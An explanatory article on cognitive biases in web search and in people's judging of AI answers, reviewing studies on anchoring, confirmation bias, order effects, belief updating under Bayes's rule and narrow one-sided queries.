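# Cognitive biases in searching for information and judging AI-generated answers

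## What is a cognitive bias in a search for information?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the correct answer to a question or the weight a piece of evidence deserves. Psychologists have catalogued such departures since the 1970s. In the 2000s, researchers in information retrieval, the field that builds and studies search engines, began to look for them in people who search the web. More recently, they have studied people who read AI answers, the text that a language model writes in reply to a question, either in a chatbot or above a list of search results. Researchers worry that people's existing beliefs and habits may lead them to a wrong answer about a medicine or a political candidate, even when better information is easy to find.

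Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between the average judgement of a person or group and a true value or norm. Suppose a hundred people look up two remedies, one that works and one that doesn't. If they reject the first about as often as they accept the second, their errors show no bias towards "yes", however many there are. If nearly all their errors are acceptances of the second, there is a bias, and it makes sense to ask which part of the search introduced it.

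### One search, stage by stage

The review *Cognitive Biases in Search* (Azzopardi, 2021) repeatedly uses the example "Does cinnamon help diabetes?" This question suits experiments because researchers can take the correct answer, "no", from a Cochrane review, a formal summary of the clinical trials on a treatment.

Someone who half believes that cinnamon helps with diabetes may type "cinnamon diabetes benefits". This is a narrow query, one whose wording presumes one side of the question, and the search engine will look for pages that match it. People searching for health information tend to phrase their queries positively, but Azzopardi doubts that this always reveals a belief. People have learned from years of use that plain keywords work and that queries containing "not" often fail, so a person with no opinion about cinnamon might type much the same thing.

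When the results appear, people usually browse only the first few, and they tend to prefer websites they already know. Some click the top result largely because it is at the top (search researchers call this position bias), and some pick headlines that match their views.

Once a reader opens a page, bias can affect how they interpret it. A hopeful reader may accept a small favourable trial without question but look for flaws in a larger unfavourable one. The reader then has to weigh the page against the other pages and against their prior belief, which is what they thought the answer was before searching. At this stage, they can give too much weight to an old conviction or a first impression.

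Finally, the person decides to stop. Many people satisfice, which means they accept the first answer that seems good enough instead of comparing all the available answers. This saves time, but the outcome then depends on which credible-looking page came up first. In one health study in Azzopardi's review, searchers who issued more queries and inspected more results gave more accurate answers, although people who try harder may also differ from the rest in other ways.

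### The main biases and how to tell them apart

| Bias | What it is | In the cinnamon search |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Giving too much weight to a starting point, either a prior belief or the first information met | A searcher who expected cinnamon to work reads three sound pages against it and still answers "probably yes". |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking, reading or interpreting information in ways that favour what one already believes | The searcher looks for "cinnamon diabetes benefits" and dismisses the one critical page that turns up. |
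| Order effect | A change in judgement that comes from the order in which a person meets the same information | The searcher answers "yes" if the favourable page comes first and "no" if the same page comes last. |
| Exposure effect | A change in judgement that comes from how long or how much a person sees one view | After twenty minutes on enthusiastic pages, a searcher with no prior opinion leans towards "yes". |
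| Availability | Judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | The searcher recalls a neighbour who swore by cinnamon and overestimates how often it helps. |
| Automation bias | A tendency to accept a machine's output and to neglect evidence against it | An AI answer endorses cinnamon, and the searcher passes over the medical site below it that disagrees. |

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The wheel gave no information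 about the answer, so any influence it had on the estimates was an error. In a web search, some influence from the first result or a prior belief is appropriate, because the first result usually ranks first for good reason and the belief may rest on a doctor's advice. To show bias there, a researcher has to show that the influence was too strong.

Anchoring is easy to confuse with primacy, the order effect in which the earliest items count most. (In recency, the latest items count most.) Reversing the list helps to separate them, because a primacy effect will then favour the items that are now first, whereas an anchor in a prior belief will not change. When the anchor is the first result, the two terms describe much the same behaviour, and Azzopardi notes that the two effects tend to occur together or at least to be conflated.

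Selective exposure, choosing to open or read material that agrees with one's view, is only one part of confirmation bias. A searcher can open equal numbers of pages from both sides and still interpret them in favour of their existing view. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* distinguishes between which results people select and how they interpret them. An exposure effect differs from selective exposure because it requires no preference for either side. Someone who has to read ten pages on one side may move towards that side's view.

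### Bias in the person, in the ranking and in the pages

A search can be one-sided even when the searcher is not biased. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) traces bias in web search to how systems rank and present content and how users process it. The supply of pages also matters. Azzopardi cites work on health questions in which up to 80% of the top-ranked documents favoured a positive answer.

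If eight of ten search results say that a remedy works, someone with no opinion who opens three at random will pick at least two favourable ones 93% of the time. To a researcher reading the click log, this would look like confirmation bias.

Biases in people and in systems can also reinforce each other. A narrow query brings up favourable pages, and the searcher clicks on them. An engine that learns from clicks then ranks those pages higher, so the next person sees a more one-sided list. Azzopardi borrows the phrase "bias begets bias" for this cycle and raises it as a concern, but does not estimate its size.

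When an AI system answers a question, it selects some of the information before the user reads anything. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that the biases of generative search systems in choosing sources compound when the systems combine those sources into an answer. In *Search under Uncertainty*, Liu and Azzopardi (2024) suggest that replies customised to a user's prompts and preferences may also reinforce the user's existing biases.

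### How researchers measure a bias

The simplest standard is the known answer to a question, usually a yes-or-no question that a Cochrane review has settled. Many experiments also record people's beliefs before and after the search, so researchers can see who changed their mind and in which direction. An early study, *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?* (Lau and Coiera, 2007), tested for anchoring, order, exposure and reinforcement effects.

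Probability theory specifies how far evidence should move a belief. Gigerenzer gives a medical example that also applies to search. A disease affects 10% of people, and a test detects it in 90% of those who have it but gives a false alarm in 10% of those who don't. A positive result is therefore nine times more probable with the disease than without it, a ratio statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The odds before the test are 1 to 9, and multiplying by nine gives 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of disease. Similarly, a searcher who gives cinnamon a 10% chance of working, then finds evidence nine times more probable if it works than if it doesn't, should end up at 50%. Stopping at 20% would be anchoring on the prior belief, while jumping to 80% would be giving the evidence too much weight.

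People can also give prior information too little weight. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Given a character sketch of one member that revealed nothing about his profession, subjects in both conditions put the chance that he was an engineer at about 50%. They ignored the proportions, which they should have used. So showing that prior beliefs influence final answers isn't enough to establish a bias. An experiment must also show that the influence was too large, which is difficult because the likelihood ratio for the evidence on a web page is seldom known. Counting correct answers is a rougher but feasible measure.

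To find out what causes a shift, researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of the material. In *Confirmation Bias in Web-Based Search*, Schweiger, Oeberst and Cress (2014) used the common belief that psychotherapy works better than drugs for depression, although the evidence suggests the two are about equally effective. Their 174 participants first read two blog posts by experts that either supported or challenged this belief, then searched a prepared collection of further posts. Because assignment was random, the experimenters can attribute an average difference between the groups' searches to the opening posts.

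Bink and colleagues adapted the method to AI answers. They randomly assigned 261 people to one of three health questions and one of three interfaces: links alone, links under an AI overview, or links and an overview plus a chatbot that coached people in checking sources. Whenever a participant tried to get the medical answer directly, the researchers had the overview's model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, return a wrong one. If people who saw the overview gave more wrong final answers, that would point to overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer when it is wrong. The researchers asked participants how familiar they were with the topic, not what they believed about it, so the study can compare groups but cannot show whether a given individual was misled or had been wrong from the start.

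Such controlled studies have drawbacks. Participants are often paid to search (about £1 for some seven minutes in Bink and colleagues' study) and have no stake in the answer. Somebody newly diagnosed with diabetes would probably search many times and also ask a doctor. The scoring can mislead too. Azzopardi points out that a participant may call cinnamon "helpful" because it can replace sugar, and the experimenter will count that as an error.

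### Are mental shortcuts errors or good rules?

Tversky and Kahneman attributed biases to heuristics, simple rules that people use in place of a full calculation. They compared these rules to the way we judge distance. The more sharply we see an object, the closer it seems, which is a sensible rule because distance blurs things, but in poor visibility it makes people overestimate distances. On their view, heuristics are mostly useful but fail in predictable ways, and experienced researchers make the same errors as everyone else when they think intuitively.

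The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer interprets the evidence more favourably. In *Why Heuristics Work* (2008), he argues that heuristics can be more accurate as well as faster because they ignore some of the available information. For example, researchers compared twelve sophisticated methods for dividing money among assets with the rule of splitting it equally, and none of the twelve did better. The complex methods had been fitted to chance patterns in ten years of past data. With fifty assets, they would have needed about 500 years of data to outperform the equal split. Gigerenzer therefore asks in which environments a given shortcut succeeds, an approach called ecological rationality.

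This is a decent argument for clicking on the first search result. If the engine puts the most relevant pages on top, people who trust the ranking save effort and lose little. Azzopardi cites an experiment consistent with this, in which people became less likely to click on the top results when the researchers made those results less relevant.

The two camps agree that shortcuts often work and sometimes fail. They disagree about how often the failures should be called biases, how much harm they do and whether people can unlearn them. Gigerenzer cites a two-hour course that raised students' share of correct probability judgements from 10% to 90%, a level that held three months later. He also cites a literature search that found little evidence that breaking the rules of logic harms people's health, finances or happiness. The argument about harm seems weaker for health searches, where the standard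 is a medical fact and a wrong answer can lead someone to a useless treatment. Habit also limits the ecological argument. Gigerenzer reports that people choose shortcuts fairly well in a new situation but tend to keep a habitual one after the experimenter changes the environment. People who learned to trust the top of a page of ranked links may likewise keep doing so now that an AI answer often sits there.

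### What the 2021 review found

Azzopardi reviewed thirty-five papers that tested specific biases with quantitative or mixed methods, plus two qualitative papers, and left out studies of algorithmic bias. The review was not systematic, so it may have missed relevant work. Psychologists and others have named more than 180 biases, and the review's table lists fourteen that researchers had tested in search. Eleven papers address confirmation bias and nine address order effects, while several of the other biases have only one paper each.

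The biases that appeared to have the most impact were anchoring, confirmation bias, exposure effects and ambiguity effects (avoiding options whose outcome is uncertain, such as unfamiliar websites). Azzopardi based this judgment on similar findings in different settings and did not pool the results to estimate the size of the effects. Some findings conflicted with it. In one study, prior beliefs had little influence on how credible people found search results, and in another, showing how popular a suggested query was did not make people choose it. Azzopardi also concluded that experimenters had found it easier to provoke biases than to reduce them.

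Azzopardi also warns that researchers who expect to find a bias may interpret their results as evidence of one and neglect more ordinary explanations, such as a lopsided supply of pages or a participant who wants to finish quickly and get paid. Vague labels make this mistake easier. Some papers call a preference for well-known websites "domain bias", while Azzopardi would class it as an ambiguity effect, and Gigerenzer argues that a label without a precise model behind it can account for almost anything.

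Confirmation bias is especially hard to study because a researcher who collects evidence for it may be displaying it. Mugg and Khalidi (2021), in *Self-reflexive cognitive bias*, quote the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who argued that the bias is pervasive and admitted that his argument might be an example of it. They think Nickerson should have worried more. If the bias distorted the research, the research is weaker evidence that the bias exists, even though the distortion would be an instance of it. Registering a study in advance offers some protection. Bink and colleagues fixed their four hypotheses and their sample size beforehand, which left them less room to steer the study toward the results they expected.

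## Do beliefs held before a search decide the answer given after it?

Lau and Coiera described their 2007 study as possibly the first to examine how cognitive biases affect people who search for information and then make a decision. They found that people who had the right answer before a search were much more likely to give it afterwards than people who started out wrong. They called this anchoring, which implies an error, but first and last answers can be linked even among people who make no error.

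### The 2007 study

For half of the study, Lau and Coiera reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 75 clinicians (44 doctors and 31 nurses) had 80 minutes to answer questions about eight clinical scenarios. For each scenario, the clinicians answered, searched a system that covered medical papers and clinical guidelines, and answered again. Lau and Coiera used the six scenarios with an identifiable correct answer, which gave them 400 search sessions.

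For the other half, they recruited 227 students at the University of New South Wales and entered them in a draw for movie tickets. The students answered health questions, such as whether you can catch hepatitis B from a kiss on the cheek or whether vitamin C helps to prevent colds. Each student answered six, but the 2007 paper counts only the first two, because the students used altered interfaces for the other four. After exclusions, 211 students and 303 sessions remained. Neither group knew that the study was about bias.

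| Group and first answer | Sessions | Right after searching | Wrong after searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, right before | 134 | 104 (77.6%) | 30 (22.4%) |
| Clinicians, wrong before | 266 | 146 (54.9%) | 120 (45.1%) |
| Students, right before | 192 | 181 (94.3%) | 11 (5.7%) |
| Students, wrong before | 111 | 69 (62.2%) | 42 (37.8%) |

Searching raised the students' correct answers from 192 to 250 out of 303, and the clinicians' from 134 to 250 out of 400. The students abandoned 62% of their wrong first answers but only 6% of their right ones. If they had tended to stick with their first answers whether right or wrong, they would have kept both kinds about equally often.

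Many of the clinicians in the "wrong" group may have had no belief to anchor on. Lau and Coiera excluded 166 of the 400 clinician sessions from one analysis because the clinician had answered "don't know" or given no confidence rating. The same rule removed only 8 student sessions, so the student figures are the better test of whether a mistaken belief persists after a search.

Lau and Coiera (2008), in *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, reported the same students' answers to all six questions. Accuracy rose from 61.2% before searching to 82.0% after it. Confidence rose as well, whether or not the student deserved it. Before searching, students felt confident or very confident about 55% of their wrong answers, and afterwards about 82% of them. (They gave fewer wrong answers by then, so the number of confidently wrong ones still fell, from 199 to 137.)

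The students then saw a summary of how earlier participants had answered, and could change their answers once more. Accuracy rose to 85.3% after this social feedback, a gain of borderline statistical significance. Students changed 34% of the answers they were unsure about and 6% of those they were confident about. 45 wrong answers became right and 14 right ones became wrong. Most earlier participants had been right, so the majority answer was usually correct.

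### Order, time and repetition

To test for other biases, Lau and Coiera needed to know which answer each page favoured. They didn't have experts read the pages for this. They worked it out from who had opened them:

likelihood ratio of a page = share of right-ending sessions in which the searcher opened it ÷ share of wrong-ending sessions in which the searcher opened it

Suppose 200 sessions on a question end with the right answer and 50 with the wrong one. If searchers opened a page in 60 of the first group (30%) and 5 of the second (10%), the page's ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. Lau and Coiera took a ratio above 1 to mean that the page pointed towards the right answer, and a ratio below 1 to mean the opposite. They recalculated the ratios for each participant without that person's data, so that no answer affected the ratios used to judge it.

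The researchers then calculated a concurrence rate, which is how often people's final answers agreed with the pages they had opened. A page counted as agreeing if its ratio was above 1 and the person ended with the right answer, or if its ratio was below 1 and the person ended with the wrong one. For example, of the 185 pages that students opened first in a session, 171 agreed with the final answer, a rate of 92.4%. If order made no difference, the rate should be about the same for pages opened first, in the middle and last.

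| Comparison | Clinicians | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrence for the first, middle and last pages opened | 75.3%, 72.8%, 73.5% (P = 0.76) | 92.4%, 89.5%, 83.8% (P = 0.026) |
| Concurrence for pages open for the least, a medium and the most time | 65.9%, 73.6%, 69.8% (P = 0.27) | 81.7%, 92.8%, 88.1% (P = 0.0081) |
| Concurrence for pages opened once and more than once | 69.4%, 73.7% (P = 0.31) | 86.4%, 87.5% (P = 0.81) |
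| First answer kept, from least to most confident | 66.7%, 60.6%, 74.6%, 83.3% (P = 0.053) | 66.7%, 71.8%, 72.9%, 79.2% (P = 0.45) |

P is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if there were no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, only the students showed order and exposure effects. Surprisingly, the pages that students read longest influenced them less than those they read for a moderate time. Repeated viewing had no detectable effect, perhaps because few people opened a page twice. More confident people tended to keep their first answers, but the pattern was borderline for the clinicians and could easily be chance for the students.

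Lau and Coiera offered several explanations for the difference between the groups. The clinician experiment wasn't designed to test for bias, and it may have been too small to detect weak effects. Clinical training might also protect against these biases, although they doubted this because other research had found the same biases in clinical decisions.

I would not put much weight on the order result.

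A common correction for running five tests in each group would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and only anchoring and the students' exposure effect would pass. The tests also treat pages opened by the same person in the same session as independent observations, which they aren't. Later papers have sometimes overstated the findings. *Manipulating Google’s Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* cites the study as showing anchoring, exposure or order bias in clinicians, but the clinician data supported only anchoring.

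The page ratios also have a weakness, because they reflect who opened a page, which may differ from how the page affected its readers. If well-informed people tend to open a certain guideline, it will get a high ratio even if none of them learns anything from it. Lau and Coiera acknowledged that their ratios and concurrence rates might not be ideal measures.

### What Bayes's rule allows

Lau and Coiera reasoned that if prior beliefs don't affect how people read evidence, people who read similar evidence should reach similar conclusions. They therefore expected that, without bias, people's answers after a search would be independent of their answers before it, and used this as their null hypothesis.

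Bayes's rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, gives a different result. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio here is the ordinary one from the medical-test example, not Lau and Coiera's ratio for a page. If one person is 70% sure that a treatment works, another is 30% sure, and both read evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the first person's odds rise from 7:3 to 21:3 (87.5%) and the second's from 3:7 to 9:7 (about 56%). They still disagree about how likely the treatment is to work, even though they read the evidence in the same way and neither made a mistake.

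With weaker evidence, they could even give opposite answers. A likelihood ratio of 2 takes them to 82% and 46%, so if an experimenter asked for a yes or no, the first should say yes and the second no. If the treatment works, the experimenter would count the second person as wrong both before and after seeing the evidence, which would look like anchoring. Their starting beliefs matter less as evidence accumulates. After three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, they would be at 98% and 92%.

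A group of perfect reasoners could therefore fail Lau and Coiera's test. To pass, they would have to find evidence strong enough to outweigh their starting beliefs, or ignore what they already knew, which is the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's subjects made with the engineers and lawyers. The 2007 result shows that prior beliefs predict final answers, but not that people gave those beliefs too much weight.

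### Knowledge and hard questions

Background knowledge, rather than how people weigh evidence, may explain some of the link between beliefs held before a search and answers given after it. Someone who knows that hepatitis B spreads through blood will probably choose better search terms and understand a medical page more easily than someone who doesn't. Lau and Coiera didn't assign beliefs at random, so the people who started with the right answer may have differed from the others in many such ways.

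The questions also varied in difficulty. In the 2008 data, 20% of students answered the vitamin C question correctly before searching and 61% did afterwards. For the question of whether mosquito bites can transmit AIDS, the figures were 69% and 98%. When researchers pool questions like these, most of the correct first answers come from the easier questions, which people also tend to answer correctly after searching.

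The 2008 results for each question allow a rough estimate of how much differences in difficulty matter. If students' final answers to each question were unrelated to their first answers, 86% of those who started right would still finish right across all eight questions, against 76% of those who started wrong, a gap of about 9 percentage points. The actual gap was 26 points (92% against 66%). Differences in difficulty would therefore account for about a third of the gap, and prior beliefs and knowledge could explain the rest.

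One finding supports the view that people really do hold on to their first answers. Clinicians who started wrong read more of the pages associated with right answers, and those who started right read more of the pages associated with wrong ones. Lau and Coiera argued that this imbalance would tend to hide anchoring, not create it. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the page ratios and on a "wrong" group that included people who had answered "don't know".

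### Judging a study by its conclusion

So far, both people in the example agree on how strong the evidence is. In practice, people often judge evidence to be better when it supports what they already believe. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced science students judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs. Practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy did the same.

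It can be reasonable to trust a study less because it contradicts what a reader already believes. Suppose that half of all studies of a remedy are sound and always reach the truth, while the other half are equally likely to come out either way, whatever the truth is. A reader who is 90% sure that the remedy works should give a favourable study a 64% chance of being sound, and an unfavourable one only a 17% chance. The unfavourable study should still lower the reader's confidence in the remedy from 90% to 75%, so a low opinion of a study does not prove that the reader ignored it.

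In this example, one favourable and one unfavourable study should cancel out, leaving the reader at 90%. It would be much more suspicious if mixed evidence made people on both sides more confident in their beliefs.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, are the usual source for the claim that beliefs held before a search decide the answer given after it. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the experiment involved 48 Stanford students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. All read two invented studies, one indicating that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Asked how their attitudes had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8, supporters reported moving an average of 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents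 1.7 points further against.

Lord and his colleagues accepted that people may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts what they have good grounds to believe. They objected to people then using the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that led them to discount it.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions even when both follow Bayes's rule. This can't happen if the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true and both people agree on how, but it can if the evidence also depends on something they disagree about. For example, suppose two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. If one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who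 is the better player.

One of their models applies this to the death penalty. It assumes that each study has a 90% chance of pointing to the truth when the expert consensus is correct, but that when the consensus is wrong, researchers' biases make each study no better than a coin flip. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't, and also expects the experts to disagree with him. Then they see two studies that conflict. The chance of a conflict is 18% if the consensus is correct and 50% if it is wrong, so both trust the experts less. Since each thinks the experts are probably on the other side, each becomes surer of their own view. Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

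Jern and his colleagues claim only that the original data can't rule out that the Stanford students reasoned like this. They also ran an experiment with 417 people, who judged which of two classes of disease a patient had and then saw two contradictory test results. The researchers varied the information so that the results should have made some people more certain and others less certain. When they also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of the people who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% in a control group. Many participants still changed their beliefs in the wrong direction or not at all, so the experiment supports little more than a tendency to reason well.

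Later studies also cast doubt on whether the original effect was real. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people and got much the same self-reported changes. But the 1979 design had no control group and relied on people's own accounts of how their attitudes had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received. They add that no replication that measured attitudes directly before and after people saw the evidence had found polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) reports that real polarization occurs after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

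Some patterns of belief change are irrational by any ordinary standard. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Someone who grew more confident in a remedy after every web page, whatever it said, would be making the same mistake. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization that people can predict in advance must be irrational, whatever their background beliefs. Under those assumptions, someone who knows that tomorrow's reading will make them surer should already be surer today.

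Dorst rejects those assumptions because evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that people can't always tell how they ought to respond to it. If you look for a flaw in a study and find one, you know it's there, but if you find none, you can't be sure whether the study is sound or you missed something. He argues that this asymmetry can make reasonable people's beliefs diverge predictably. His argument is more controversial than Jern's because it requires changing the standard of rationality.

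### Later search experiments

*Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, by White and Horvitz, is the closest later test of the 2007 result. Paid online participants rated the chance that a medical treatment worked, from 0 to 100, before, during and after looking at Bing search results. The treatments had all been assessed in Cochrane reviews, with equal numbers that helped, that didn't help and that had inconclusive evidence. These ratings improve on right-or-wrong answers because they can show a belief weakening without reversing.

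Across 1,890 search tasks, beliefs before and after were strongly correlated (r = 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A third of beliefs didn't change at all, and two thirds of the changes were 20 points or fewer. The results were similar when the researchers balanced the pages for and against each treatment and put them in random order, so an unbalanced list can't fully explain why beliefs changed so little. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* (White, 2014), an earlier study with yes-or-no medical questions, also found that searching only slightly affected beliefs.

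Participants' first beliefs were correct in only 35.6% of tasks, and guessing would have given about 33%, so knowledge can't explain much of this persistence. Searching didn't help overall either, because people gave up correct beliefs about as often as incorrect ones. The students in Sydney had searched trusted medical sources, whereas the top Bing result was correct for only 34.1% of the questions.

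White and Horvitz also found that people who were more confident beforehand changed their beliefs less (r = −0.48). That is sensible when confidence rests on good evidence, but these people were much more confident than their accuracy justified. Some may have responded reasonably to the pages given their confidence, and their mistake was being too confident before they searched. The most extreme beliefs changed least, and 85% of the people who began at around 0% stayed there. Under Bayes's rule, no evidence can change a belief of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero, but hardly anyone has grounds for such certainty about an unfamiliar treatment.

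Participants may also have held on to their beliefs partly because they read little. In about 60% of tasks, they opened no pages and relied on the list of results. Their beliefs moved by about 17 points on average in those tasks, compared with 26 points when they opened three or more pages.

People can also change their answers substantially after a search, for better or worse. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) compared web search with AI chat on four tasks. Nearly all participants ended with the correct answer on two of them, but on another, the share of correct answers fell from 64% to 36% while confidence rose.

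### How to isolate an error

An experiment would have to control both the prior belief and the evidence to show that people give their prior beliefs too much weight. Researchers could create the belief by giving randomly chosen participants initial evidence of known strength, such as the result of a test with a stated error rate. This would remove differences in knowledge. Everyone would then state a probability before and after reading the same further evidence, also of known strength.

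Bayes's rule would then give the correct final answer for each person. If someone at 30% read evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moved only to 40%, they would have treated the ratio as about 1.6. A group that got no further evidence would show how much people's answers drift without it. The researchers would also need to check whether participants showed the same shortfall when the evidence agreed with them, because people who respond too weakly to all evidence are cautious, not especially attached to their own side.

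This is hard to do with real web pages, since nobody knows their exact likelihood ratios. Reversing the order of the evidence avoids the problem. If one group reads page A and then page B, and another reads B and then A, Bayes's rule requires both to reach the same final belief, however strong the evidence on each page is. Any reliable difference between the groups would be an error, provided both had read and remembered the two pages equally well.

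## Do people search for and read what agrees with them?

In most of White and Horvitz's search tasks, people opened no pages, so what they learned depended on the list of results their query returned. People can favour their own side both when they word a query and when they choose which results to read. These two biases need separate evidence, because a one-sided query can fill the list with pages that agree with the searcher before they choose any.

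### Why people look for a "yes"

A positive test strategy is the habit of testing an idea by looking at cases where it should hold. The standard demonstration is a number game that Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. He answered "yes" if a triple fitted and "no" if it didn't. Typically, someone would guess "numbers that go up by two", try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear "yes" both times and announce the guess as the answer. Wason's rule was any three numbers in rising order. They would have discovered the mistake by trying 1-2-3, expecting a "no" and hearing "yes".

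Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases people expect to fit their guess is often a good strategy, and that it fails in Wason's game because his rule is so much broader than most people's guesses. People may therefore use it without wanting to prove themselves right. When the thing someone is looking for is rare, these positive tests usually find mistakes faster than testing cases they expect not to fit. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 foods a person eats give them a rash, and they suspect 20 foods, only 10 of which do. If they eat a food they suspect, there is a 50% chance that nothing happens and they learn that their list is wrong. If they eat one they don't suspect, the chance that they get a rash and learn this is 10 in 980, or about 1%.

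A query such as "ibuprofen rash" is a positive test in this sense, and it's much more efficient than reading everything about ibuprofen. But a search engine returns pages that match the words in the query, while Wason answered "no" whenever a triple broke his rule. "Caffeine health benefits" will bring up pages about benefits whether caffeine is good or bad for people on balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that favourable pages dominate the results 95% of the time if caffeine is good and 85% of the time if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so someone who started out 50% confident that caffeine is good should end up at 53%. The query is a sensible way to find out what the benefits are, but a searcher goes wrong by treating the results as if they showed whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

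### How often queries take a side

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote queries to learn more about them. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis then rated the direction of each query from 1 to 7. For caffeine, 1 meant "more related to health risks" and 7 meant "more related to health benefits". A query counted as narrow if it was rated anything other than 4, the midpoint.

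Even on this generous definition, only 9% to 34% of the queries were narrow, depending on the topic. The direction of the queries correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs on every topic (0.13 to 0.24). When 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Squaring these correlations shows that beliefs can account for between under 2% and about 12% of the variation in query direction.

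Real searches look similar. Of the 73 most common Google queries about caffeine, each with at least 1,000 searches a month, 26% were narrow.

In the food and drink study, only 8% of people said they were looking for confirmation, and leaving them out reduced the correlation slightly, from 0.34 to 0.31. People may not know or admit their motives, so the other 92% weren't necessarily neutral. But the results fit the positive test strategy, which would lead people to write queries that reflect their beliefs even when they simply want to know the answer.

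### What a one-sided query does to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky measured the effect of the wording itself by randomly assigning 1,658 people to one of two opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Participants ran their assigned query on Google, uploaded a screenshot of the results and rated their opinion.

The table gives the differences between groups as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

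| Topic | Narrow queries | Correlation of query with prior belief | Effect of assigned query on Google (d) | Effect with ChatGPT 3.5 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (doubtful) |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
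| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |
| A food or drink of one's choice | not given | 0.34 | 0.35 (recalculated) | not tested |

Some of these effects are large. People who searched for caffeine's benefits ended at 5.06 on the seven-point scale, those who searched for its risks at 3.51, and those who searched for both at 4.43.

To test whether participants took the assigned words as a hint about what to think, the researchers showed 251 people the same results from the balanced caffeine query, but let them believe that the results came from a search for benefits, for risks or for both. The three groups' beliefs about caffeine did not differ, so the results themselves must have caused most of the shift. The finding also suggests that people adjust little for the query when they interpret results. Someone who thinks they searched only for benefits, but sees that half the results are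 about risks, has reason to take the risks more seriously. With roughly 84 people in each group, though, the test could have missed a small adjustment.

The last row of the table comes from a more natural test. 674 people named a food or drink they were unsure about and typed their own query into what they thought was a new search engine. Regardless of their wording, it returned Google's top ten results for either the health benefits or the health risks of the item. Average beliefs were 4.30 among people shown results about benefits and 3.62 among those shown results about risks.

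The paper reports an enormous effect size for this difference (d = 1.97), but that figure can't be right. For two groups of about equal size, d is roughly twice the t value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, so the reported t of 4.51 with 672 degrees of freedom implies a d of about 0.35. With a gap of 0.68 points, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.95, so the 1.97 is probably the standard deviation, printed in place of the effect size. The effect is real but modest, and in scale points it is less than half as large as the one for caffeine.

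In the chatbot study, 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 (released by OpenAI in 2022) to one of the two opposite queries. The answers acknowledged the other side but still moved beliefs by about half a standard deviation on three of the four topics. The caffeine figure is doubtful because the paper reports a d of 0.1 with a P value below 0.001. With around 97 people per query, a d of 0.1 would have a P value near 0.5, so one of the two numbers is wrong. Leung and Urminsky also found the effect for caffeine on Microsoft's GPT-4 version of Bing, introduced in 2023. That system sometimes broadened queries, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Both systems are generations behind today's, so these results don't show how a current chatbot would answer.

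The shift in beliefs can also change what people do. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, 346 undergraduates searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% picked the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.
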